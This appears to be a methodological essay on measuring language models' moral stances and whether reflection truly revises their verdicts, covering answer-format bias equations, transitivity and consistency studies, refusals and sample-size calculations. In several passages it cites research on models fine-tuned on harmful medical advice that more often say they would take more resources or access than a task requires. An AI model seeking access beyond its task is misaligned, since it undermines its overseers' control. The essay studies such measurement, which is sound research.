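The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The stance θ runs from −1 to +1, and Huang estimates it separately, from numerical ratings. Susceptibility, m, is the push from the answer format, in the same units as the stance. A negative m pushes towards "no". The last quantity, s, sets how decisive the model is. For a given stance, a smaller s makes the answers more one-sided.

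The next table gives the bias b for a model with a susceptibility of −0.1, at three stances and two levels of decisiveness.

| Stance (θ) | Bias if s = 0.2 | Bias if s = 0.05 (more decisive) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.24 | −0.76 |
| 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| 0.6 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

The format pushes equally hard in every cell, yet the measured bias ranges from none to −0.76. Greater decisiveness makes the bias much worse when the model has no lean and hides it when the lean is clear. A study with mostly clear-cut scenarios would therefore find little bias even in a highly susceptible model, and two studies with different scenarios could easily find different amounts of bias in the same model.

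Huang's fits suggest different reasons why three configurations had almost no average bias. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a bias would have been easy to detect. Its estimated susceptibility to the answer word was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.09. This makes it the best candidate for a model without the bias, although the interval includes the −0.1 in the table. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and the fit suggests that a pull towards "no" and a pull towards the first answer largely offset each other. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was so decisive (s = 0.03) that the dilemmas can't be used to estimate its susceptibility.

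Decisiveness (s) describes how strongly a model's stance affects its answer scores, whereas sampling temperature controls how those scores become an answer. Every configuration ran at temperature 1, but s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. Huang also examined two open models whose answer probabilities he could read directly. Their sampled answers matched those probabilities at an effective temperature of about 1, as expected, while s was around 0.3.

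To test the equations, Huang used the fit for Claude Haiku 4.5 to predict its average bias on ten new dilemmas before decoding any of its yes/no answers. He predicted a word term of −0.44 and observed −0.49, and he predicted a position term of −0.37 and observed −0.32. The averages were close, but the predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for word and 0.39 for position. Assuming that the old averages would carry over gave a better forecast for position but a worse one for word. The equations are a reasonable account of why bias depends on the dilemma, but they aren't accurate enough to correct individual verdicts.

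This distinction also matters when models reflect, because a reasoning mode can change a model's susceptibility and decisiveness as well as its stance. If reasoning only weakened a pull towards "no", a study using only the question "Do you approve?" would record more approval, and researchers could mistake this for a change of view.

### Measuring stance without yes or no

Huang estimates θ from the same 24 rating forms used to measure repeat noise. The forms use a scale from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100 and vary the moral term ("acceptable", "right" or "should"). Half of them reverse the scale so that a low number means approval. Huang takes the difference between the ratings of the two courses of action. If the lie averages 7 out of 10 and the truth averages 4, the stance is +0.3 in favour of the lie.

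Ratings also vary with the form, but by much less than the yes/no answers. The typical variation between forms was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration, whereas the largest yes/no bias was 0.91. The moral term accounted for 44.6% of this variation, more than any other source, and the choice between the two scales accounted for almost none. Some of the moral term's effect may be legitimate, since an act can be acceptable without being what you should do.

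Huang's other method removes the answer options. The model reads the dilemma and states in its own words the one course of action it would take. Two language models from different companies then independently classify the reply as choosing one course, choosing the other or making no clear commitment. Across 21 configurations and 23,035 replies, both classifiers found a commitment in 97.5% of cases. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the reply committed to a course at all.

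This is far better than the 66% agreement in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's check, but Huang's task was much easier because the models were told to choose one of two known courses of action. He also checked 120 unusually difficult replies himself without seeing the classifiers' answers. He nearly always agreed with them about which course a reply favored, but less often about whether the model had committed to it (88% for one classifier and 78% for the other), so a model that becomes more hesitant after reflection would be harder to classify.

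Huang correlated the stance from free text with the stance from ratings across the dilemmas in each of the 21 configurations, and the median correlation was 0.87. Free text agreed equally well with z from the balanced binary questions. Three quite different ways of asking put the dilemmas in a similar order, which is good evidence that they measure something beyond the answer format.

On several dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, Gemini 3 Flash favoured the act that most of the other models rejected. In one named "Rwanda", its stance was +0.99, while the average for the other models was −0.67. It seems safe to conclude that the model really did lean the other way and had not misread the scale. It gave high numbers when high meant acceptable and low numbers when low meant acceptable, argued for the act before rating it, and chose the same act in free text.

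The correlation has limits that matter for studies of reflection. As in MoralChoice, the text of each dilemma never changes, so the effect of a loaded word wouldn't average out. There were at most 20 dilemmas per configuration, and the models may have seen them in training. A correlation is also unaffected by any shift that is the same for all the dilemmas. If reflection made a model 0.2 more favourable to every act, its stances before and after would still correlate perfectly. To detect such a shift, a researcher has to use the same method both times and compare the stances directly.

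## Whether stable answers show a moral view, and unstable answers show none

A model can revise a moral view only if it has one. Huang's results suggest that models lean one way or the other on particular dilemmas, whatever the answer format. But some researchers doubt that there is any view behind verdicts that change with the wording. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) asks whether a model's answers come from a stable core of values or just from a random process.

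### The sceptical argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A moral view should survive rewording.
2. Models' verdicts often don't survive rewording.
3. So models have no moral views, only responses to prompts.

The claim that a view should survive rewording is plausible only for rewordings that don't change the moral question. It also depends on answers expressing views accurately. Someone who overlooks a "not" in a questionnaire may give the wrong answer and still have a view. Similarly, a model biased toward the word "no" may have a moral leaning that its answers don't reflect. It is more reasonable to expect a view to appear as a tendency across many wordings than as the same answer every time.

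How often moral verdicts change with rewording depends on the model and the edit. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), which examined whether models reason consistently across ethical schools of thought, found contradiction rates from near zero to 78%. It concludes that language models don't reliably maintain stable normative commitments. That is fair of models in general, but a rate near zero is evidence against the premise that verdicts change with rewording.

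*Do LLMs Have Values?* reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 were highly consistent in mathematics but not in a subjective task, predicting the emoji in a tweet. In that task, they gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the queries over five runs at temperature 0.2. Several emoji can suit the same tweet, so this result is weak evidence about moral values.

The sceptic's weakest step is to infer from unstable verdicts that the model has no view. Every verdict, including a person's, is a response to a question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva make the more careful claim that verdicts are "co-produced by narrative form and task scaffolding", which leaves room for the model to contribute. The sceptic has to rule out the possibility that unstable verdicts come from a view that the answer format distorts, from a weak lean, or from several views that the model draws on at different times.

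### People also change their answers

People's moral judgments also shift with the order of scenarios and the wording of the question, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* notes. If such instability proved that a model had no moral views, it would prove the same about people.

A sceptic could answer that models are much less stable than people. Cheung and colleagues found a larger gap between "yes" and "no" in models than in people, and an earlier study cited by Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that framing moved models' moral judgments more than people's. But the survey on context sensitivity found shifts of similar size, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* treats the comparison as unsettled. Even if models are less stable, the sceptic would still have to say how much instability shows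 that a model has no moral view.

The comparison with people removes an argument against moral views in models, but it gives no reason to think models have them. There are other reasons to think people have moral views: they act on them, remember them the next day and feel guilty when they fall short. A model that judges a dilemma in a new conversation has no memory of its last verdict.

### Clear cases and close calls

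Models appear to waver mostly on ambiguous scenarios, given the link between entropy and flips. On clear-cut scenarios, most of the models in MoralChoice favoured the commonsense action. This pattern is difficult to reconcile with the claim that models have no moral leanings. Wavering may even be appropriate when two options seem almost equally good, since a judge then has little reason to choose the same one every time.

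Entropy measures how much a model's answers vary, so using it to explain the variation would be circular. To show that the scenario's difficulty causes the variation, researchers need an independent measure of ambiguity, such as how much people disagree about the case.

The sceptic can also explain the stable verdicts without assuming the model has a moral view. If nearly everything a model read about an act in training condemns it, the model will probably condemn it too, however the question is worded. This tendency would still be real, but it may only reflect what people usually write.

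Close calls matter most in studies of reflection because they leave the most room for a change of mind, but they are also where a model is least likely to have a view before reasoning. A model that favors neither side of a dilemma and then settles on an answer after reasoning may have formed a view, but it had no earlier view to revise.

### A lean behind the answers

The strongest evidence against the sceptic comes from averaging over many questions. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 moral vignettes that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Most models gave care and fairness more weight relative to authority, loyalty and sanctity than the Americans did. Models from different providers also differed systematically. Since the models judged the same vignettes, the prompts alone can't explain these differences.

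*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research finding that moral foundations are "linearly decodable" from a model's internal activations, which means a simple classifier can identify them. This shows that the model represents moral content, but not that its verdicts depend on it. The review also cites gaps between models' abstract principles and their concrete judgments, as well as justifications that change with the user's apparent identity.

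An average can also suggest a tidier set of values than the individual answers contain.

### Whether choices form a ranking

If a model judges cruelty worse than cheating, and cheating worse than disloyalty, it should judge cruelty worse than disloyalty. Choices that follow this pattern are called transitive. If choices are not transitive, no ranking from worst to least bad can describe them.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* tested five models for transitivity, with reasoning switched off. The researchers took a one-sentence violation of each of seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical well-being, and had the models choose the worse violation in each of the 21 possible pairs. They used six such groups of violations, ranging from most to least severe, and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and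 60 in total. They read each model's answer probabilities directly, which avoided sampling noise.

| Standard | What it requires | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The model follows a single ranking at least 50% of the time on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| High certainty | The model follows a single ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture | The probabilities could come from drawing one of several rankings at random for each choice | 13 of 60 |

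The mixture standard tests the possibility that a model has several moral views and draws on different ones at different times. For any three violations x, y and z, it requires:

P(x worse than y) + P(y worse than z) − P(x worse than z) ≤ 1

If a model picks x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time, at least 80% of its rankings must have both x above y and y above z, so it must pick x over z at least 80% of the time. Seven violations impose further conditions, so the researchers checked each set against all 5,040 possible rankings. Only 13 sets passed, which gives little support to the idea of several coherent views.

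The 36 passes on the weak standard are more impressive than they look, because a model that favoured one side of each pair at random would pass only about once in 400 sets. Of the 2,097,152 ways to choose a winner in each of 21 pairs, only 5,040 are transitive.

But much of this structure depended on the order of presentation. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, reversing the pairs changed the ranking or how the choices failed to form one. In one case, Grok ranked the physical-care violation worst of the seven in one order and second least bad in the other.

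A position bias could even create a ranking. Suppose the researchers always listed the violations in the same sequence, with cruelty before cheating and cheating before disloyalty. A model that always picked the first option would make perfectly transitive choices, but its ranking would reverse if the researchers swapped the order within each pair. Transitivity is therefore good evidence of a moral ranking only if the ranking stays the same when the order changes. GPT-5.2 came closest to meeting this condition, passing the weak standard in 10 of its 12 sets and giving matching results across both orders at three of the six severity levels.

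### How averaging can create a ranking

When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak and the mixture standards. All four ranked violations of physical care as worst and violations of loyalty as least bad. But Gemini hadn't passed the mixture standard in any individual set, and the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok each differed from all of that model's individual rankings.

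A small example shows how this can happen. The figures are the probabilities of judging one violation worse than another.

| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 90% | 40% | None |
| Second set | 40% | 40% | 90% | None |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% | A, B, C |

In each set the choices go round in a circle, but the average gives a clear ranking that the model never followed.

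This weakens the evidence from averages but doesn't remove it. The transitivity study combined different violations, whereas Scherrer and colleagues averaged over forms of the same dilemma to cancel out position bias. A balanced average can still misrepresent every answer in it. The evidence of a lean is better when separate methods agree on individual dilemmas, or when an average over some question forms predicts the answers to others.

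The averaged rankings may not reflect values. People had rated the physical-care violation as more serious than the loyalty violation at every severity level, so the models may just have been picking the more serious act.

The study also cites research that found human moral judgments to be transitive. This gives the sceptic a partial reply to the comparison with people, whose answers may vary with wording and still follow a ranking. However, the models had no chance to reason before answering, and the researchers leave open whether reasoning would add structure.

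### Coherence compared with random choice

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, looked for coherence with a method from economics called revealed preference, which infers what someone prefers from what they choose when their options are limited. In October 2024 he gave 39 models five statements, one of which was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. The scale ran from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In each of 160 rounds, the models picked one of 100 options, each a complete set of five answers. Seror restricted the options so that a model often had to move away from its preferred answer on one statement to get closer to its preferred answer on another.

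If a model picks one option when another is available, its later choices shouldn't imply that it prefers the other. Seror gave each model a score, which equals 1 when there are no such contradictions, and compared it with the scores of 1,000 simulated sets of random choices from the same options. Seven of the 39 models beat at least 95% of the random sets, when about two would be expected to if all were choosing at random. The group therefore showed some coherence, but the test couldn't distinguish most models from random choosers.

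The models that passed included Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, but not the more capable GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 405B. The highest score was only 0.417, although Seror argues that the scores probably understate coherence because a model's preferred answer may not have been among the 100 options. The task may also have been too confusing. Several models chose "Option 1" in every round, which suggests that they weren't comparing the answers. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence that a model has no moral view.

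Passing isn't strong evidence of a view either. Llama 3.2 1B's choices were coherent enough to pass, but they didn't match the answers it had given freely before the restricted rounds. It had strongly disagreed with all five statements, while its restricted choices fitted preferred answers between 2.2 and 2.8, close to the middle of the scale. Seror also warns that coherence may come from imitating the training text and doesn't show genuine moral understanding.

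### Training a model to be consistent

Stable answers don't require good judgment, since a model that replies "permissible" to everything never changes its verdict. *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind study, describes a more realistic case, in which researchers trained the small model Gemma-4 4B on 156 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables*. A logic solver had checked that the two duties in each dilemma, as formally encoded, couldn't both be fulfilled.

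For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical framework, such as utilitarianism. It then judged which of two arguments was better, comparing each pair in both orders. Training rewarded the arguments that won. The researchers hoped that learning to argue well would also teach the model to judge well, and they tested the model on separate material before and after training.

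| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options are reversed (high-ambiguity MoralChoice) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to option order, but its verdicts still favored whoever was telling the story. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to base them on the easiest available premise, which is often the one in the user's prompt.

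They got even greater consistency without training, by putting four worked examples in the prompt. With carefully chosen examples, reversing the options changed only 2.1% of verdicts, but the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts. With randomly chosen examples, the figures were 4.3% and 81.4%.

The evidence that the model's moral judgment got worse is weaker. Choosing the moral of a fable is partly a test of reading comprehension, and accuracy fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model also scored its own acceptance of framing. A larger Gemma model confirmed the increase, but it found acceptance in 54.3% of the original replies instead of 5.2%, so only the direction of the change is reliable. The researchers ran each version of the training once, on one small model.

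The drop in order flips might also be partly due to the model becoming more decisive. The tests used a temperature of 0.7, so some verdicts would have changed between two runs in the same order. A more decisive model would have fewer of these changes, even with the same position bias. Even so, the model's consistency on one test improved a great deal without a matching improvement in the other qualities the researchers measured.

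### Rewordings that should change the verdict

A model's answers can also be stable because they don't reflect differences that matter. Schröder and colleagues took 30 short descriptions of moral or immoral acts and changed their meaning by altering a few words, sometimes a single letter. They asked 374 people to rate either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions.

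| Change | People's ratings | GPT-4o mini's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" becomes "to shave him" | −2.94 → +0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| A campaign to free "wrongfully" convicted prisoners becomes one to free "rightfully" convicted prisoners | +2.60 → −1.35 | +3.86 → +3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats becomes setting traps to kill rats | −2.78 → +1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

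On average, people's ratings moved by 2.20 points, GPT-4o mini's by 0.42, GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.18. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B tuned on psychology experiments, and its ratings moved by 1.25, so the tuning made little difference.

GPT-4o mini's ratings of the original and altered acts had a correlation of 0.99, which would have counted as nearly perfect consistency if the edits had been harmless paraphrases. The models' ratings of the original acts also had correlations of at least 0.97 with people's ratings, so testing for consistency or for agreement on familiar examples would not have revealed the problem.

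Some of the altered acts were bizarre, such as closing a lift door on "an elderly mosquito". A model might treat a strange word as a typing error and rate the more familiar act, which is often a sensible way to read a message. But the models were told that odd wording wasn't a mistake, and the prisoner example isn't odd. All four models are old, so the size of the gap may not apply to current ones.

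A good test of moral judgment therefore needs two kinds of edit. In the wedding speech case, moving the wedding to a rainy Saturday shouldn't change the verdict. But if your friend is giving the same speech again tomorrow and asks for honest criticism to improve it, many people who would accept the original lie would no longer accept lying to her.

If researchers choose relevant edits that most people agree should reverse the verdict, they can calculate:

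responsiveness = flip rate after relevant edits − flip rate after irrelevant edits

An ideal judge would change its verdict after every relevant edit and no irrelevant ones, scoring 100% − 0% = 100%. A model that always gives the same answer would score 0% − 0% = 0%, and one that tosses a coin would score 50% − 50% = 0%. Neither responds to the facts, but the first would get a perfect result on a test with only irrelevant edits. It is best to report both flip rates and their difference, because 20% − 0% and 60% − 40% give the same score but describe very different models.

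Researchers could also use both kinds of edit to test a model with and without reflection. If reflection reduced verdict changes after relevant edits as well as irrelevant ones, it would have made the model more rigid without improving its judgment.

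## When a change after reflection counts as revision

Revision is a change of stance caused by reflection, so a researcher has to show both that the stance changed and that reflection caused the change. A higher share of "permissible" answers after reflection shows neither, because a model's answers can change while its stance stays the same.

### Three things that reflection can change

Huang's equations for questions on which "yes" (p₊) or "no" (p₋) endorses the act also help to separate revision from other effects of reflection:

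p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

Here θ is the stance, m is the bias from the answer format, and a smaller s means a more decisive model. Reflection could change any of the three, but only a change in θ counts as revision.

Suppose a model leans slightly towards an act, with θ = 0.1 and m = 0. If s is 0.2, it endorses the act with probability σ(0.5), or 62%. If reflection lowers s to 0.05, the probability becomes σ(2), or 88%. The probability of endorsement has risen by 26 percentage points, but the model's stance has not changed. The table compares this case with two others, all calculated from Huang's equations.

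| What reflection changes | Values | Endorsement when "yes" is favourable | Endorsement when "no" is favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | s falls from 0.2 to 0.05 (θ = 0.1, m = 0) | 62% → 88% | 62% → 88% |
| Stance | θ rises from 0.1 to 0.4 (m = 0, s = 0.2) | 62% → 88% | 62% → 88% |
| Susceptibility | m goes from −0.2 to 0 (θ = 0.1, s = 0.2) | 38% → 62% | 82% → 62% |

When only susceptibility changes, the majority verdict on "Do you approve?" reverses, but average endorsement over both questions rises only from 60% to 62%.

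Asking both questions doesn't separate decisiveness from stance, because those two rows are identical. Scenarios where the model leans the other way can help separate them. At θ = −0.1 and s = 0.2, the model endorses the act 38% of the time. The same gain in decisiveness would lower this to 12%, while the same increase in stance would raise it to 73%. If reflection moves most endorsement rates further from 50% in the direction they already leaned, greater decisiveness is the simplest explanation.

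A move across 50% is more informative. In Huang's equations, the average of p₊ and p₋ is above 50% when θ is positive and below 50% when it is negative, whatever the values of m and s. If the true average crosses 50% after reflection, the stance must have changed sign. This inference assumes, as Huang does, that the two questions push the model equally hard in opposite directions.

To measure a change in stance that stays on one side of the line, the researcher needs something other than two-way answers, such as ratings of each course of action. Ratings also help when a model is nearly certain. If θ falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and s is 0.1, endorsement stays above 99%, so only the ratings can show the change.

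Reasoning can make a model more decisive. When Huang switched it on in two open models, s fell from 0.270 to 0.145 in Qwen3.6 and from 0.295 to 0.129 in Nemotron 3 Nano. At an unchanged stance of 0.1, the fall in Qwen3.6 would raise endorsement from 59% to 67%. Ratings are an imperfect measure too. Nemotron's ratings also spread over more of the scale, which might reflect a change of view or just fuller use of the scale. Fuller use would keep the dilemmas in the same order and on the same side of zero, so changes in order or sign are better evidence of revision.

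### Why counting flips misleads

Suppose a model endorses an act 70% of the time and reflection has no effect. One run before reflection and one run after will still give different verdicts 42% of the time. If reflection instead raises endorsement to 90%, the verdicts will differ 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9), so a real effect makes flips less frequent in this case.

| Endorsement before | Endorsement after | Pairs that differ | "No" to "yes" | "Yes" to "no" |
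|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 42% | 21% | 21% |
| 70% | 90% | 34% | 27% | 7% |
| 70% | 50% | 50% | 15% | 35% |

The rise from 70% to 90% and the fall from 70% to 50% are both shifts of 20 points, but subtracting the 42% noise floor from their flip rates gives −8 points for the rise and +8 points for the fall. This is because the flip rate mostly reflects how divided the model is in each condition. Subtracting the flips in one direction from those in the other recovers the shift, which for the rise is 27% − 7% = 20 points.

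That net figure can still be zero if reflection makes some scenarios more acceptable and others less acceptable. It is therefore better to compare the share of endorsements for each scenario, over many runs and question forms.

Even these comparisons will show some difference by chance. With ten runs per condition and the same 70% endorsement rate in both, the two observed shares will differ by about 16 points on average, in either direction. A study that reports the average size of the changes, ignoring their direction, needs to calculate the same figure for two sets of runs without reflection as a baseline.

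### Verdicts that seem to correct themselves

Researchers sometimes ask a model to reconsider only the verdicts they regard as mistaken. This can make reflection look effective when it does nothing.

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering "yes" to each of 1,000 scenarios, and the researcher thinks "yes" is the better answer. The first run produces about 300 "no" verdicts, which the researcher counts as mistakes. In a second run of the identical prompts, about 210 of these will become "yes", so 70% of the mistakes will appear corrected. About 210 of the 700 original "yes" verdicts will also become "no", which keeps the overall "yes" rate at about 70%, but a researcher who looks only at the mistakes won't see this.

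Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An extreme first result is partly luck, and the luck usually doesn't repeat. The same effect occurs when researchers choose the scenarios that moved most in a pilot study. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how further training on harmful medical advice changes a model's behaviour. In a preliminary run, the share of well-behaved answers to one type of question fell by about 18 percentage points. Kaplan chose that type for closer study, wrote new questions, and found a drop of 12 points. The preliminary estimate was imprecise, so chance may explain the difference, but he notes that some shrinkage is expected after this kind of selection.

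A researcher can avoid the problem by including every scenario, or by rerunning the selected ones both with and without reflection and comparing the new verdicts. If 90% of the selected scenarios become "yes" with reflection and 70% do so without it, the effect of reflection is 20 percentage points. The original verdicts can't serve as the baseline because the scenarios were selected for having "no" verdicts.

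### A design that can detect revision

Most steps in a sound design come from existing work, and the rest are inferences from the examples above. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the statistics for comparing language models on the same questions, and its formulas apply equally well to comparing one model with and without reflection.

| Step | Problem it addresses | Basis |
|---|---|---|
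| Repeat runs with and without reflection | Sampling noise | Miller; Kaplan |
| Use the same balanced question forms in both conditions | Response-form bias | Scherrer and colleagues; Huang |
| Add a control turn with no moral content | Effects of extra text | Inference from Kaplan's filler experiment |
| Word the reflection request in several ways | Effects of a particular phrase | Inference from Himmelreich's advice to vary prompts |
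| Analyse refusals | Comparing different sets of answers | Himmelreich |
| Log dates and system fingerprints | Drift on the servers | Himmelreich; Huang |
| Resample scenarios when calculating intervals | False precision | Miller; Kaplan; Huang |

Kaplan asked each of 40 model configurations every question twice and calculated the difference between the two sets of answers. He calls this a null test because the true difference is zero. On questions about self-interest, the average difference was 0.6 percentage points, and a typical configuration differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. A study of reflection could do the same with its verdicts to measure its noise floor with the same statistic as its main result.

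Each run with reflection must generate its own reasoning. Suppose a model endorses an action half the time without reflection, and when it reflects, it settles firmly on either side equally often. Across many separate reflections, it would still endorse the action 50% of the time. A researcher who generated one piece of reasoning and sampled 20 final verdicts from it would see all 20 agree, and might mistakenly report a large shift.

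Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In one of his examples, a temperature of 0 triples the variance between questions. Reading the answer probabilities directly is better where possible. This works when the model answers immediately, but with reflection the verdict also depends on the reasoning text, so the reflection condition still requires repeated runs.

Kaplan found differences of up to about 3 points between server instances running the same unmodified model, which is another reason to alternate calls between the two conditions.

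If another model classifies free-text verdicts, it should use the same instructions in both conditions. Kaplan argues that a classifier's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same. The biases may change if reflection makes the answers longer or more hedged, so people should check a sample from each condition.

### The control turn and the reflection request

A request to reflect adds text to the conversation, and that text may change the verdict for reasons unrelated to morality. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) studies more generally whether activities such as doing research unintentionally shift a model's beliefs.

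Kaplan tested the effect of extra text by replacing a model's reasoning with filler. He had trained one version of Qwen3.5 on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and another on correct advice only. He asked both whether they would take more resources or access than a task required. The table shows how much less often the version trained on mostly harmful advice gave the well-behaved answer.

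| Text before the answer | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| None | 23 points |
| 256 tokens of repeated dots | 15 points |
| 256 tokens of a repeated sentence about thinking carefully | 15 points |
| 256 tokens of the model's own reasoning | 5 points |

The model's reasoning narrowed the gap by 18 points, and meaningless filler narrowed it by about 8. Without the filler condition, researchers would have credited the whole 18-point reduction to the content of the reasoning. The effect of filler is uncertain, however. After seeing the data, Kaplan made four comparisons between filler and no reasoning, and the interval for the difference excluded zero in only one.

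An earlier version of the experiment used filler text with content of its own, including a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto. Most of the answers that followed were about the trip. A control text can be too distracting, so researchers should check that the model still answers the moral question.

Researchers usually can't insert filler into the reasoning of a model they can reach only through a company's interface. They can instead give the model a non-moral task of similar length, then present the full dilemma again. *Principled Under Pressure* used a length-matched task for the same purpose. Comparing reflection with this control estimates the effect of the moral content, and comparing the control with a direct answer estimates the effect of the extra turn.

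The wording of the reflection request also needs care. "Are you sure?" suggests that the first verdict was wrong, while "Explain why this is the right verdict" invites the model to defend it. A researcher could compare these with "List the strongest reasons on each side, then decide" and "Take some time to think about this case". If only "Are you sure?" changes the verdict, the model may be reacting to the implied criticism. Separate results for each request would show this pattern, which a single average would hide.

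### Refusals and missing answers

Suppose a researcher prompts a model 100 times without reflection and gets 45 "permissible" verdicts, 45 "impermissible" verdicts and 10 refusals. With reflection, 100 prompts produce 45 "permissible" verdicts, 15 "impermissible" verdicts and 40 refusals. If the researcher drops the refusals, the share of "permissible" verdicts rises from 50% to 75%, although their number hasn't changed.

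A simple check is to count every refusal first as one verdict and then as the other. The share of "permissible" would then be between 45% and 55% without reflection, and between 45% and 85% with it. These ranges overlap, so the data don't establish a shift towards "permissible", only that the model refuses more often with reflection.

Refusals can also hide a strong leaning toward one verdict. GPT-4o mostly refused or evaded Himmelreich's question "Should I pull the lever?", but when he asked "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?", it answered "Yes" 99% of the time. If reflection only made a model stop refusing the first question, its approval rate could rise a great deal without any revision.

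Some answers go missing for technical reasons. In one of Huang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with maximum reasoning often put its answer in bold with a full stop inside the bold markers. His strict decoder rejected 2,400 answers, all but one of which were recoverable. It rejected more answers on dilemmas where the model had a weaker stance, so dropping the rejected answers would have disproportionately removed answers to those dilemmas.

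Long reflections can also hit the token limit before the model finishes. In his main experiments, Kaplan discarded such replies and asked again. When he instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and let the model answer, the gap between the two trained versions was about 4 points, compared with about 1 point in the main experiment. He suggests that the longest deliberations showed more of the effect of harmful training, although this evidence is exploratory. Researchers should therefore report how often a model fails to finish and how they handled those cases.

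### Intervals that resample scenarios

The bootstrap is a common way to calculate a confidence interval. The researcher draws a new set of scenarios from the original set, allowing repeats and including each scenario along with all its runs and paraphrases, then recalculates the effect. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Resampling individual calls would make the result look too precise. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, treats repeated samples as clusters. In Miller's example, which is not about morality, accounting for related questions tripled the standard error. In Kaplan's data, the similarity between answers to paraphrases of the same question multiplied the variance by up to three.

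With few scenarios, even the right bootstrap can overstate precision. Huang simulated his own method with 18 dilemmas and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time on average. Results whose intervals only just exclude zero therefore deserve some caution.

If a researcher tests 100 scenarios separately at the 5% level, about five will show a statistically significant effect even if reflection has no effect on any of them. *evalci* adjusts for the number of comparisons, including any that the researcher might not report.

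### How many scenarios a 10-point shift requires

Miller's formula gives the number of scenarios needed to detect an average shift of δ:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A / K_A + σ²_B / K_B) / δ²

The first two numbers correspond to a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. K is the number of runs per scenario in each condition, σ² is the average variance of a single run, and ω² measures how much the true shift varies between scenarios.

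For a 10-point shift, δ is 0.1. Suppose σ² is 0.2 in both conditions, as when a model gives its less common answer about 28% of the time, and the true shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, so ω² is 0.04. A pilot study should replace these assumed values.

| Runs per scenario in each condition | Scenarios needed | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 346 | 692 |
| 5 | 95 | 950 |
| 10 | 63 | 1,260 |
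| 50 | 38 | 3,800 |

Ten runs per scenario is a reasonable compromise if scenarios take a lot of work to write. The runs can cover different question forms, for example two runs of each of five forms. Adding a control turn increases the number of calls by half.

Because the effect of reflection differs between scenarios, the study would need 32 of them to reliably detect a 10-point shift, even with unlimited runs. With 20 scenarios, the smallest shift it could reliably detect would be about 12.5 points. Miller's examples, which compare two different models, use more cautious values (σ² = 1/6 and ω² = 1/9). With those values, detecting a 10-point shift would require 349 scenarios with one run each or 114 with ten runs each.

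A claim about a single dilemma needs many more runs of that dilemma. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% takes about 290 runs in each condition, though a rise from 70% to 90% takes only about 60. Ten runs per scenario can support a claim about the average effect, but they rarely show which verdicts the model revised.

A study that finds no significant shift should report how large a shift it could have missed. Kaplan does this with a 90% interval. If the interval runs from −2 to +6 points, the data are compatible with both no effect and a rise of almost 6 points. Huang warns that failing to detect a bias doesn't show that there is none.

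### Further tests of a real change

Even if a shift passes these checks, the model may only have become more decisive, or the shift may depend on accidental features of the conversation. Three further tests help determine how much the model has changed. Except where a source is named, they are inferences from how models produce verdicts.

The shift should go in the same direction when the researcher rewords the scenario. If reflection had no effect, independent estimates from three wordings would all shift the same way a quarter of the time, and estimates from six wordings would do so about 3% of the time. Requiring identical verdicts would be too strict. Wang and Koch reworded a random fifth of their scenarios twice, and the most common rating was the same in all three wordings for only 50% to 75% of dilemmas, depending on the model and condition. But the order of the dilemmas by stance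 changed little, with rank correlations of at least 0.87. A consistent direction could also reflect greater decisiveness, so the ratings have to move as well.

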